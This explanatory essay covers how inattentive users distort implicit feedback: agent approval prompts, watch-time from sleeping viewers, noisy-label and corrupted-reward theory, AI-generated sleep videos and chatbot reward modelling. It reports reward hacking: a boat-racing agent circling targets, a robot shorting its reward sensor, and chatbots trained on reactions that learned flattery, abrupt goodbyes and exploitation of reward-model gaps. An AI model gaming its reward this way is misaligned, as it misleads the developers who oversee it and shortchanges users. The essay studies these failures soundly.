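P(good, given a yes) = P(yes, given good) × P(good) / P(yes)

The chance that an approved proposal is good can't be more than the share of all proposals that are good divided by the share that the user approves, because a user can at most approve every good proposal. This limit holds however carefully the user reads.

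Suppose half of all proposals are good. If the user approves 60% of them, a yes can raise the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to at most 83%. If she approves 97%, a yes can raise it to at most 51.5%, because she is also approving nearly all the bad proposals.

Information theory gives a similar answer without any assumption about how many proposals are good. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. If a user approves a share p of proposals, each decision carries on average

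−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| | 60% approval | 97% approval |
|---|---|---|
| Information in one yes | 0.74 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Information in one no | 1.32 bits | 5.06 bits |
| Average per decision | 0.97 bits | 0.19 bits |

At a 97% approval rate, each approval carries about a seventeenth of the information it would carry at 60%, and most of the information in the log comes from the rare refusals. These figures are upper limits on what the decisions can reveal about quality. A user who approves 60% of proposals by tossing a weighted coin produces 0.97 bits of information per decision, but none of it is about the proposals.

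Claude Code users approve 61% of plans, close to the 60% case, and 97% of individual commands, as in the 97% case. A developer should therefore learn much more about what users think of the agent's work from an approved plan than from an approved command. However, rejecting a plan may simply be the usual way of asking for a small change.

### When frequent approval is reasonable

A careful user would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the proposed commands were good. If 97% of commands are good and she approves exactly those, all her decisions are correct and her approval rate is 97%. Someone who approves without reading and happens to click "no" 3% of the time has the same rate, so the approval rate alone can't distinguish the two users.

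Some evidence supports this more favourable reading. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. According to The Decoder, experienced users approved more automatically but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had stopped checking each step in advance and instead intervened when something went wrong.

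That is a sensible way to supervise a reliable agent, but developers' trust does not always appear to match the risk. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were no more likely to use other safeguards.

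The planted commands are better evidence than the surveys or the approval rate because the researchers knew which answers were right. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones and approve 97% of all commands. Approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.9%, so it is weak evidence that the command is safe.

A user's trust can therefore be justified even though her approvals are poor evidence about the commands. A programmer who works in a sandbox, keeps backups and has found her agent reliable for months can reasonably click "yes" 40 times without reading, just as someone can reasonably leave a rain recording playing all night. Her clicks are decent evidence that she trusts the agent and her backups, but very weak evidence about the fortieth command. A company that trained a model on each click as a separate judgement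 would be counting one opinion 40 times.

Approval clicks are becoming less common. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, so actions that pass the check go ahead without a prompt. For those actions, the record contains no approval from the user. It shows only that the action passed the check and that the user, who may or may not have been watching, did not interrupt.

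## When inattention averages out and when it misleads

A user who doesn't interrupt a coding agent or stop a film may be satisfied or absent. Simple arithmetic shows when a service can resolve this uncertainty by averaging over many users.

### A model of attention

Let v be the chance that an attentive person likes an item, and t the chance that a person is attentive. Assume that attentive people stop any item they dislike and press "like" on any item they like, while inattentive people do neither.

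A default-yes signal, such as watch time under autoplay, then turns negative only when someone is paying attention and dislikes the item. A default-no signal, such as a like, turns positive only when someone is paying attention and likes it. This gives

chance of a positive default-yes signal = 1 − t(1 − v)

chance of a positive default-no signal = tv

Suppose 80% of attentive people like a chess lesson, 30% like a repeat of a quiz show, and 60% of people pay attention to each.

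| | Chess lesson | Quiz repeat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive people who like it | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Positive default-yes signals | 88% | 58% | 30 points |
| Positive default-no signals | 48% | 18% | 30 points |

The lesson still ranks first on both signals. Inattention shrinks the gap to 60% of its true size, so the service needs two and a half to three times as many people to measure it equally well, which is feasible for a large service.

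Now suppose that 90% of people pay attention to the lesson, but only 20% pay attention to a droning narration that 30% of attentive people like. The default-yes signal is positive for 82% of the lesson's audience and 86% of the narration's. Out of 100 people, 18 notice that they dislike the lesson and stop it, but only 14 stop the narration, because most of its audience isn't paying attention. Even an item that no attentive person liked would score higher than the lesson if fewer than 18% of people paid attention to it.

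More data makes this worse. The narration comes out ahead about three-quarters of the time with 100 people per item, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

Likes rank these two items correctly, at 72% and 6%, but they can underrate an item that few people attend to. Suppose 20% of people attend to a rain recording and 90% of those people like it. It gets likes from 18% of its audience, while the quiz repeat, if 90% of people attend to it, gets likes from 27%. Likes then rank the quiz repeat higher even though a larger share of attentive people like the rain recording, while the default-yes signal ranks the two correctly.

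The two signals are biased in opposite directions, so a service can learn something by combining them. Dividing the share of people who press "like" by the share who deliberately stop removes the effect of attention, since tv / t(1 − v) = v / (1 − v). The ratio is 4 for the chess lesson and 0.43 for the narration, which ranks them correctly. Most satisfied viewers never press anything, but the ranking still holds if the same fraction of satisfied, attentive people press "like" for each item. That condition probably fails for sleep recordings, because someone who is drifting off has a good reason not to reach for the phone.

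The model also covers careless clicks. If inattentive people say yes with probability g, the chance of a positive signal is tv + (1 − t)g. For autoplay g is 1, and for a like button it is near 0. A permission prompt requires a click, but g is also close to 1 for users who approve everything without reading, so for them the prompt behaves like a default-yes signal.

### The same problem in minutes

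Watch time can produce larger errors than yes-or-no responses because one sleeper can log as many minutes as dozens of attentive viewers. Suppose attentive viewers watch a one-hour documentary for an average of 24 minutes, while 5% of its audience fall asleep and log all 60 minutes. Attentive viewers watch a six-hour sleep narration for an average of 6 minutes, while 40% of its audience fall asleep and log 180 minutes each. Average watch time is then about 26 minutes for the documentary and 76 for the narration, even though attentive viewers watched the documentary four times as long.

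documentary: 0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × 60 = 25.8 minutes

narration: 0.60 × 6 + 0.40 × 180 = 75.6 minutes

Attentive viewers stay with the documentary four times as long as with the narration, but the narration gets almost three times as much watch time because sleeping viewers account for 95% of its minutes. It would still get more watch time than the documentary if only 12% of its audience fell asleep.

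The obvious fixes only partly help. If the service counts at most an hour per play, the narration still leads the documentary by 27.6 minutes to 25.8. If it uses the share of the video that played, the documentary leads by 43% to 21%. But the narration's producer can then cut it to 90 minutes, which the sleepers will play to the end, and its score rises to 44%.

The narration could still be good. If the 40% who fell asleep had put it on to help them sleep, they may have got more from it than anyone got from the documentary. Some of the people who stopped after six minutes may be the dissatisfied ones, because they wanted to sleep and couldn't.

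The 180 minutes don't measure what the sleepers valued, because for most of that time the player was running after they had fallen asleep. Suppose each of them had set a timer to stop the player after 30 minutes, by which time they were asleep. The narration's average would fall from 75.6 minutes to 15.6, well below the documentary's, even though the same people had slept equally well.

Whether a service should recommend the narration or the documentary depends on what the person wants. Someone going to bed may want the narration, while someone who wants to learn about the Tudors after dinner probably wants the documentary. A single average for each video mixes the two situations, so a recommender that relies on it will offer the narration to both people.

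### Errors that more data can remove

Machine-learning researchers have studied the harmless case in detail. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied how a program can learn to sort examples into two classes when some of the labels it learns from are wrong. They assumed that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. The attention model with equal t meets this assumption. Under autoplay, a true no is recorded as a yes with probability 1 − t, and a true yes is never recorded as a no. When the signal is a like, a true yes is recorded as a no with probability 1 − t, and a true no is never recorded as a yes.

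They proved that the best classifiers for the noisy and correct labels differ only in their thresholds. Suppose 60% of people pay attention and the rest always give a positive signal. A service that recommends every item whose signals are more than half positive will then recommend anything that more than 17% of attentive people like. Its threshold is much too low, but it ranks the items correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper about classifying particles, makes the same point, that a program can learn the best scoring function directly from such labels and only the threshold is difficult to find.

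A service that knows t can also undo the error. For a default-yes signal,

v = (share of positives − (1 − t)) / t

For the chess lesson with 60% attention, this gives (0.88 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.80, the correct value. Natarajan and colleagues apply a correction of this kind to the training loss. But dividing by a small t also magnifies chance errors.

Their other method gives the two labels different weights. With 60% attention under autoplay, each deliberate stop should get a weight of 0.7 and each uninterrupted play 0.3. For likes, each like should get 0.7 and each absence of a like 0.3. Hu and colleagues likewise treated silence as weak evidence. On an artificial dataset, the methods classified more than 88% of examples correctly even with 40% of the labels wrong.

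These guarantees don't extend to attention that varies by item. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) describes non-uniform noise, where the error rate can differ from one example to the next, and treats noise that depends only on the true class as a special case. Suppose the service applies an average t of 0.55 to both the chess lesson and the droning narration. It would estimate that 67% of attentive people like the lesson and 75% like the narration, so the narration would still wrongly rank higher. Using the correct t for each item gives the true figures, 80% and 30%, but the service would have to measure attention for each item.

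Attention can also depend on what the recommender does, such as when it shows a video. Suppose half of attentive people like a certain video. At 8 pm, when 90% of viewers are attentive, it gets a positive default-yes signal 55% of the time. At 1 am, when only 30% are attentive, it gets one 85% of the time. If a recommender experiments with timing, its late-night choices will look more successful, even though attentive people are no more likely to like the video at that hour.

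### Corrupted rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, to choose actions that earn a high reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. The agent must still do well by the true reward, a task they call the reward corruption problem. This is harder than coping with ordinary noise because the observed reward may be wrong on average.

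In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. In another, a household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

In their formal model, each state s of the world has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ that turns it into the observed reward:

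observed reward = Cₛ(r(s))

In most states, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it returns 1 regardless of the true reward. For a recommender, a rain recording playing at 2 am is a similar state, because the minutes accumulate whatever the listener thinks of the recording.

Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can solve the problem if any true reward and any corruption are possible. Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. For example, people who leave the rain on all night might be grateful for it in one world and sleep badly because of it in the other. The logs are the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case regret, the shortfall compared with an agent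 that knew the true reward, is therefore at least half the largest regret any agent could have.

Real services know more than this, for example that viewers probably don't hate everything they finish. But Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that knows that only a few states are corrupt and tries to estimate the true rewards. In the worst case, it does almost as badly as possible because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. A company that suspects some of its watch time comes from inattentive viewers is in a similar position until it gets other evidence.

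The difficulty comes from what the paper calls self-observation, which means the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state has an inflated reward, the agent therefore never gets evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state without being in it.

In a simple example, there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 or both be 1. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and it sees 0 and 1 from each, then it knows those are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

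More generally, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe that reward either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that can be corrupt. If at most two states are corrupt, five observations are enough, because at least three of them are correct and therefore agree.

A service could get decoupled feedback by asking a listener at breakfast about the recording she played overnight, since her answer doesn't depend on whether she was awake at 3 am. But five measures calculated from one playback log are not five independent observations. If she was asleep, the minutes played, the share of the recording played, and a thumbs-up predicted from both will all be wrong together. The theorem also assumes that uncorrupted observations are exactly right, which careless survey answers are not. It supports using evidence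 from different sources, but it is a poor guide to how many are enough.

Everitt and colleagues also propose a method for agents without other evidence. Instead of always choosing the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random from those above a threshold. If high-reward states are plentiful, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(share of states that are corrupt))²

on a scale where 1 is the worst. This is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. The method works well when corrupt states are rare, but that becomes less likely once people can earn money by creating them.

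### Impulse and absence

Viewers who are wide awake can also log minutes they don't value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

Like the recommender by Agarwal and colleagues, their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q, and so wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self carries on after each item with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. Let m be the average value of an item while the thoughtful self is interested, and W the value of whatever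 the person would otherwise do with the time. Then

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (m − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the thoughtful self doesn't open the app. The table below uses m = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Net value per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
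| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them, until she suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some heavy users delete their accounts. But sessions can also lengthen because the user is getting more out of them. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9, the session lengthens to 10 items and its value doubles to 20. A platform that saw sessions grow from five items to nine or ten could not tell from that alone whether its users were better or worse off.

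Moreishness isn't always harmful either, since a change that makes items more moreish can also make them more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter if a short series would have been enough. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value.

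Their model fits someone scrolling at midnight much better than someone asleep. It subtracts W for every unwanted item because the user could be doing something better, but a sleeper is already doing what she wants. Suppose she enjoys the usual five items, falls asleep, and 14 more play. The log shows 19 items, more than the impulsive user could reach before quitting, but the session is still worth 10 to her.

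She therefore has no reason to quit, so the platform never gets the warning that the impulsive user eventually gives by leaving. A long-term test based on return visits may even count the overnight play as a success. It mostly harms other people, whose recommendations are based partly on her watch time, and the makers of videos that are recommended less as a result.

Absence also makes one of the paper's suggested tests unreliable. Kleinberg and colleagues propose introducing autoplay and comparing how much viewing rises for different kinds of video. If celebrity gossip gains far more than educational science, gossip is probably more moreish. Sleep narrations might gain more than either because they keep playing after viewers fall asleep, and a platform would be wrong to conclude from this that they are moreish.

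Surveys should separate the two cases better. In the model, if p is larger than q, average satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. It has no reason to fall among people who meant to go to sleep, because an extra hour of playback makes no difference to them. Long sessions with low satisfaction could therefore indicate impulse, while long overnight sessions with steady satisfaction could indicate sleep. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a service and comparing their answers with their logs. People who meant to fall asleep would show a large difference but not much regret.

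### Sleep videos

So far, the items have been fixed. In practice, producers see which videos accumulate minutes and make more of them.

404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* (2025) begins with a reporter who falls asleep to YouTube most nights. A long shriek woke him at about 3 am. It came from the AI-generated narrator of a two-hour history video for sleep, which autoplay had chosen. The video had 2.3 million views, and the shriek came an hour and a quarter in. The reporter had never seen the channel before. He went back to sleep, and the next night his homepage was full of videos from that channel and several like it.

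This is only an anecdote about one night, but it fits the way autoplay feeds its own choices back into the recommender. He noticed the fault only because it was loud enough to wake him. He would have slept through a narrator quietly giving the wrong date for a battle.

Roytburg (2025), in *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire makes $700,000*, profiled Adavia Davis, whose most lucrative channel is a "Boring History" channel of six-hour documentaries to sleep to. AI generates the scripts, pictures and narration, and a video can cost as little as $60 to make. Davis told Fortune that his viewers are often asleep. "I do everything in my power to trick watch time," he said, because watch time earns him money.

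Some of his tricks need an alert audience. He has flashed a spider on the screen for a split second so that viewers would rewind to check, and misspelled words so that they would pause and correct him. The sleep videos don't need viewers to be alert after the first few minutes.

Davis put his network's revenue at $40,000 to $60,000 a month and its running costs at about $6,500. Fortune saw payout records and screenshots consistent with roughly $700,000 a year. At about two million views a day, Davis's revenue range works out to between 67 cents and a dollar per thousand views. At that average rate, a $60 video recovers its cost after 60,000 to 90,000 views. The average includes celebrity gossip and Minecraft channels for children, and the article doesn't separate out the income from sleeping viewers.

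Such margins attract competitors. Davis posted a promotional video showing how he made the sleep histories, and within days saw scores of copycats. He expects large media companies to crowd out individuals by about 2027. A recommender can't treat misleading items as rare accidents, because other producers copy the ones that succeed. This copying raises the share of corrupt states in the model by Everitt and colleagues.

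The competition is hard on people who do the research. Pete Kelly, who runs the YouTube channel History Time, told 404 Media that somebody can now produce in a day what used to take six months, often with inaccurate pictures. If income were proportional to minutes watched, the narration in the earlier example would earn 2.9 times as much as the documentary per person who started it, before counting the difference in cost.

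Listeners have good reasons to want these videos. The 404 Media reporter wanted something long about a subject he didn't know much about, and nearly all the videos on his homepage ran for more than three hours. A long recording also spares the listener a sudden change of voice or volume when the next one starts. Davis has tried narrated horror stories because some people like to fall asleep to them. None of this requires original research, which is partly why a cheap video can satisfy these listeners as well as an expensive one. The listener is no worse off with the cheap one unless she also learns something false from it, such as a wrong account of the Tudors.

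### Background music and scripts for distracted viewers

Music services usually count streams rather than minutes, which favors short tracks. Spotify counts a stream once a track has played for 30 seconds. A sleeping listener won't notice one track ending and the next beginning, so a playlist of 30-second rain tracks can produce 960 streams over an eight-hour night, while one of three-and-a-half-minute songs produces about 137.

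Spotify said in *Modernizing Our Royalty System* (2023) that hundreds of millions of people listen to functional recordings such as white noise and nature sounds, and that some uploaders cut them into very short tracks to collect more royalties. From 2024, it required such recordings to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, and it said it would work with rights holders to pay for them at a fraction of the music rate. The longer minimum cuts the maximum number of paid streams from eight hours of noise from 960 to 240, and the lower rate reduces the value of each.

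This is a sensible way to discount unattended play without banning something people want. But it is crude, because it also discounts plays by someone who chose the recording carefully and is listening closely to the waves. It also leaves out quiet piano music, which people can just as easily leave playing all night, because that counts as music.

Producers can also adapt to an audience that is awake but looking elsewhere. In the n+1 essay *Casual Viewing*, Tavlin (2024) reported that several screenwriters who had worked for Netflix said a common request from its executives was for characters to announce what they were doing, so that people with the programme on in the background could follow it. These few accounts don't establish how many scripts changed or whether engagement data prompted the request.

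Writing that explains what is on screen may well help someone who is ironing, just as radio drama has always had to explain what listeners can't see. But it makes the programme more tedious for someone who is watching closely. A playback log can't be used to compare the gain to one viewer with the loss to the other, because it records a completed episode for both if the attentive viewer keeps watching anyway.

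### Changes to platform rules

YouTube has tightened its rules on mass-produced videos several times since 2025. *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (MPR News, 2025) reports that YouTube widened a ban on earning money from "repetitive" content to cover "inauthentic" content, which it called a minor update. None of the people 404 Media interviewed for its article on sleep histories had noticed any effect from YouTube's promises to act.

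In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting low-quality AI videos a priority for the year, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026*. By June the company had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify such videos, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. People who make their own videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown penalised them too.

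YouTube's more detailed rules on which channels can earn money took effect in July 2026. They cover videos that look as if they came from a template or may feel repetitive "after watching several videos in a row from the same channel", in YouTube's words as quoted by Tubefilter. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* describes further categories for emotionally manipulative videos and for AI personas that discuss subjects such as health and finance. The Desk (2026) reported that the rules don't ban AI material as such.

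Repetition is an awkward test for sleep videos. Someone who has found a voice that puts them to sleep probably wants the next video to be much the same, and is unlikely to be awake for several in a row. A strict reading of the rule could therefore cost a channel its income even though it suits its listeners well. The surveys are more promising because they ask viewers directly, but a survey about a sleep video should ask how the person slept as well as whether the video was interesting.

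Music services have gone further. Tidal announced a ban on AI-generated tracks in late November 2026 (Kotzer, 2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*). YouTube said in a post on 4 December that it excludes fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*), though those tracks can still earn advertising revenue (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*).

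The December rule reduces the reward for supplying cheap AI music for overnight play, but it depends on who made a track, not on whether anyone heard it. An AI song therefore loses its subscription income even if people play it attentively every day, while a pianist's sleep album can still earn that income as listeners sleep.

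## Training and testing language models on user behaviour

After a chatbot answers a question, it waits for the next message, so a user who stops paying attention adds nothing to the record. Inattention therefore shows up mostly as missing data. The exceptions are people who approve text or code without reading it and people who leave a coding agent to work alone.

### What a chatbot or coding assistant can log

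| Behaviour | What a developer might infer | What inattention might look like |
|---|---|---|
| The user replies | The answer interested her | She asks for something the answer already contained |
| She says nothing | The answer was poor, or was all she needed | Somebody called her away before she read it |
| She copies the answer | It was useful | She pastes it into an email unread |
| She asks for another answer | The first was bad | She skimmed it and missed the part she wanted |
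| She accepts suggested code | The code was right | She presses the key out of habit |
| She edits the code | It was nearly right | No edit appears, because she hasn't looked |
| She lets an agent finish | The work was going well | She was at lunch |
| She returns the next day | She values the service | She comes back to fix an error she missed |

Most of these are default-no signals, and the absence of a signal means different things for different requests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it.

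Accepting suggested code is in principle a default-no signal, because the programmer has to press a key. When a programmer presses the key every time, accepting code is more like approving permission prompts, which users nearly always do. An unattended agent run is a default-yes signal, because it counts as a success unless someone steps in.

### Meta's social chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a company uses these signals. The team developed the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use the characters for companionship and entertainment, so there is rarely a correct answer to check responses against. The team's stated goal was to raise engagement.

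They built 15 versions, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. They tested each of the last eight in a seven-day A/B test, which typically sent 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one.

The tests had two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week when a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the characters at all. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

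Depth can be misleading because the new version may change which users are in the average. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each with the old version. With the new one, they still send 20 each, and five newcomers send four each. Depth falls from 20 to 18.5 messages per person, although nobody has lost interest.

A week of engagement across thousands of people doesn't show which of two sentences a chatbot should have written. The team therefore trained reward models to score individual answers. The main one learned from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. Others, called user signal models, each predicted one thing that real users might do after an answer:

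- continue the conversation within 10 minutes, which the team called p(continue)
- react with a "love" emoji
- react with a thumbs-up
- react with a thumbs-down
- write explicit feedback

p(continue) assumes that a good answer makes people want to keep talking. But a user who reads a message, makes dinner and replies after 40 minutes counts as not continuing, as does one who got what she wanted and put the phone away. A user who replies "what do you mean?" counts as continuing.

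These errors also depend on what the chatbot writes. Suppose 100 people ask a character for a bedtime story. If it tells the whole story, 20 people reply within 10 minutes, partly because many of the others are asleep. If it stops halfway and asks whether to go on, 70 reply. A model trained on p(continue), the probability that the user replies, would learn to interrupt its stories.

### Four biases in users' reactions

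In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that p(continue) and the thumbs-up model largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. They still decided against using either directly in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

| Bias | What users did | What went wrong in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer | It favoured long answers over asking what the user meant |
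| Ending bias | Gave a thumbs-up as the conversation closed | It favoured flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" |
| Inconsistent ratios | Gave very different shares of positive reactions to, say, romantic role-play and image requests | It could score the type of request instead of the answer |
| Confounding context | Showed satisfaction or annoyance in earlier turns | It gave too much weight to the earlier mood and too little to the latest answer |

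The first two biases can arise even when users are paying attention. Someone who asks for a birthday message and gets the reply "Who is it for?" has good reason to type a name instead of pressing a button. They approve the finished message because that is what they came for. People who say goodbye politely may also have read every word.

Inattention may partly explain the other two. If people look closely at a picture they have requested but skim a long piece of role-play, they will react to the two at different rates even when the quality is the same. A user who hasn't read the latest answer may also approve it because the previous three were good. But an attentive user might do the same out of gratitude for the whole conversation, and Nie and colleagues did not measure attention, so we can't tell from their data how much inattention contributed.

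*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how the ending bias affects chatbots trained on it. Users tended to give "love" reactions when closing a conversation. Chatbots trained to earn more of these reactions said "bye" more often and ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version closed conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye even in response to gibberish.

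A "love" reward therefore pushes a chatbot to end conversations, while p(continue) pushes it to prolong them. Averaging the two might produce sensible behaviour, but only by luck, because neither measures whether the conversation should have ended. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests rewarding "love" only when a separate helpfulness score is high.

Nie and colleagues used user signals more cautiously, through rejection sampling. The developers generate several answers to the same message, rank them based partly on p(continue) and the thumbs-up model, and train the chatbot on the best one if its score is high enough. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeatedly generates new answers and is trained to favour those that score well, which gives it many more chances to produce answers that a reward model overrates.

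### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, the team calculated its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer above the old one's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on conversations from real users.

Version 12 scored 70.7%, which looked like a large advance, but in the A/B test its breadth rose by only 0.05% and its depth fell by 2.9%. One warning sign had been its win rate of only 43.7% on conversations with internal testers, which meant that the reward model for those conversations scored the old version higher more often than not.

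Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of answers that the reward model had seen too rarely to judge well. Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. In a separate experiment, the team hid emojis from the reward model, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was imitating the emojis already in the conversation.

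The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a danger sign. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement rose again. That is encouraging, but one failure and three successes are little evidence for an exact threshold.

Nie and colleagues also cite version 12 as a reason for keeping user signal models out of direct reinforcement learning. But version 12 is poor evidence about inattention, because a chatbot can exploit gaps in a reward model even if everyone who supplied a label read carefully.

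### Labels on which raters agree

The team relied mainly on annotators because it could control the quality of their work. But annotators disagree too, and Nie and colleagues tested how much their disagreement matters. Three annotators independently judged each pair of answers in a set taken from user conversations. Nie and colleagues then trained reward models in three ways: on the pairs where all three annotators agreed, on every label including the contradictory ones, and on one randomly chosen label per pair.

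The table gives the share of pairs on which each model chose the same answer as the annotators. The results are for reward models that score one answer at a time.

| Training labels | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

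Training appeared to achieve almost nothing when judged by single labels, but it added about four percentage points when judged by unanimous ones. A second type of reward model, which compares two answers directly, improved by 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and by 5 to 5.8 on unanimous ones.

Errors in test labels hide improvement because a better model gets marked wrong on the faulty ones. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then

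measured improvement = true improvement × (1 − 2e)

With 30% of test labels wrong, a four-point gain shrinks to 1.6 points. Errors in the training labels mattered much less here. Models trained on one random label did as well as those trained on unanimous labels, as one would expect if the errors mostly cancelled out.

Careful annotators can also disagree, because engagement is, as Nie and colleagues describe it, inherently subjective. Careless annotators can also be unanimous. Three who toss coins to choose between two answers will all agree a quarter of the time, and three who always choose the longer answer will agree every time.

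Careful labels also go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of that month's live conversations, but on only 50% to 51% in the next three batches, no better than guessing. The team had to keep collecting labels as the chatbots and their users changed.

### Estimating what silent users thought

Annotators are expensive, and users produce silence for nothing. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work for the social media company Xiaohongshu, propose a way to learn from silence without treating it as dislike. Their method, ImplicitRM, takes copying as the example and starts from a simple equation:

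Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if she likes it, and T is 1 if she is inclined to act on her opinion. The earlier formula for likes had the same structure, with attention in place of T. T covers more than attention because a user who reads the answer carefully may still have no use for a copy.

The equation sorts users into four groups, and only one of them leaves a mark.

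| Group | Likes the answer (Y*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copies it (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates y, the chance that a user likes a given answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that she is disposed to act. If she doesn't copy the answer, Bayes' rule gives the chance that she belongs to each silent group. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, these are

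positive and passive: y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

negative and active: (1 − y)t / (1 − yt)

negative and passive: (1 − y)(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose an estimated 70% of people like an answer, and only those people would ever copy it. If the answer is casual conversation and only 20% of them would copy it, a user who doesn't copy it still has a 65% chance of having liked it. If the answer is code and 90% of them would copy it, that chance falls to 19%.

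Training then uses these chances as partial labels. The uncopied conversation counts as 65% of a yes and 35% of a no, while a copied answer counts as a full yes. The system adjusts both networks to fit these labels, recalculates the partial ones and repeats both steps.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss that users' real opinions would give, if the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct. This condition is hard to meet, because anyone who knew those chances would already know most of what the method is meant to find out.

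For a single answer, the log alone can't show both how many users liked it and how many of those copied it. If 20% of users copy an answer, perhaps 80% liked it and a quarter of those copied it, or perhaps 25% liked it and four-fifths of those copied it. Exchanging the two rates, y and t, for every answer also leaves the predicted rate of copying unchanged, so identifying which network estimates preference requires information from outside the copying record. A second signal with a different error, such as users deliberately stopping an answer, could help.

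The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether users like the answer is independent of how they act. Inattention may break this assumption, since people in the mouse and gaze study who preferred an answer tended to have read further into it.

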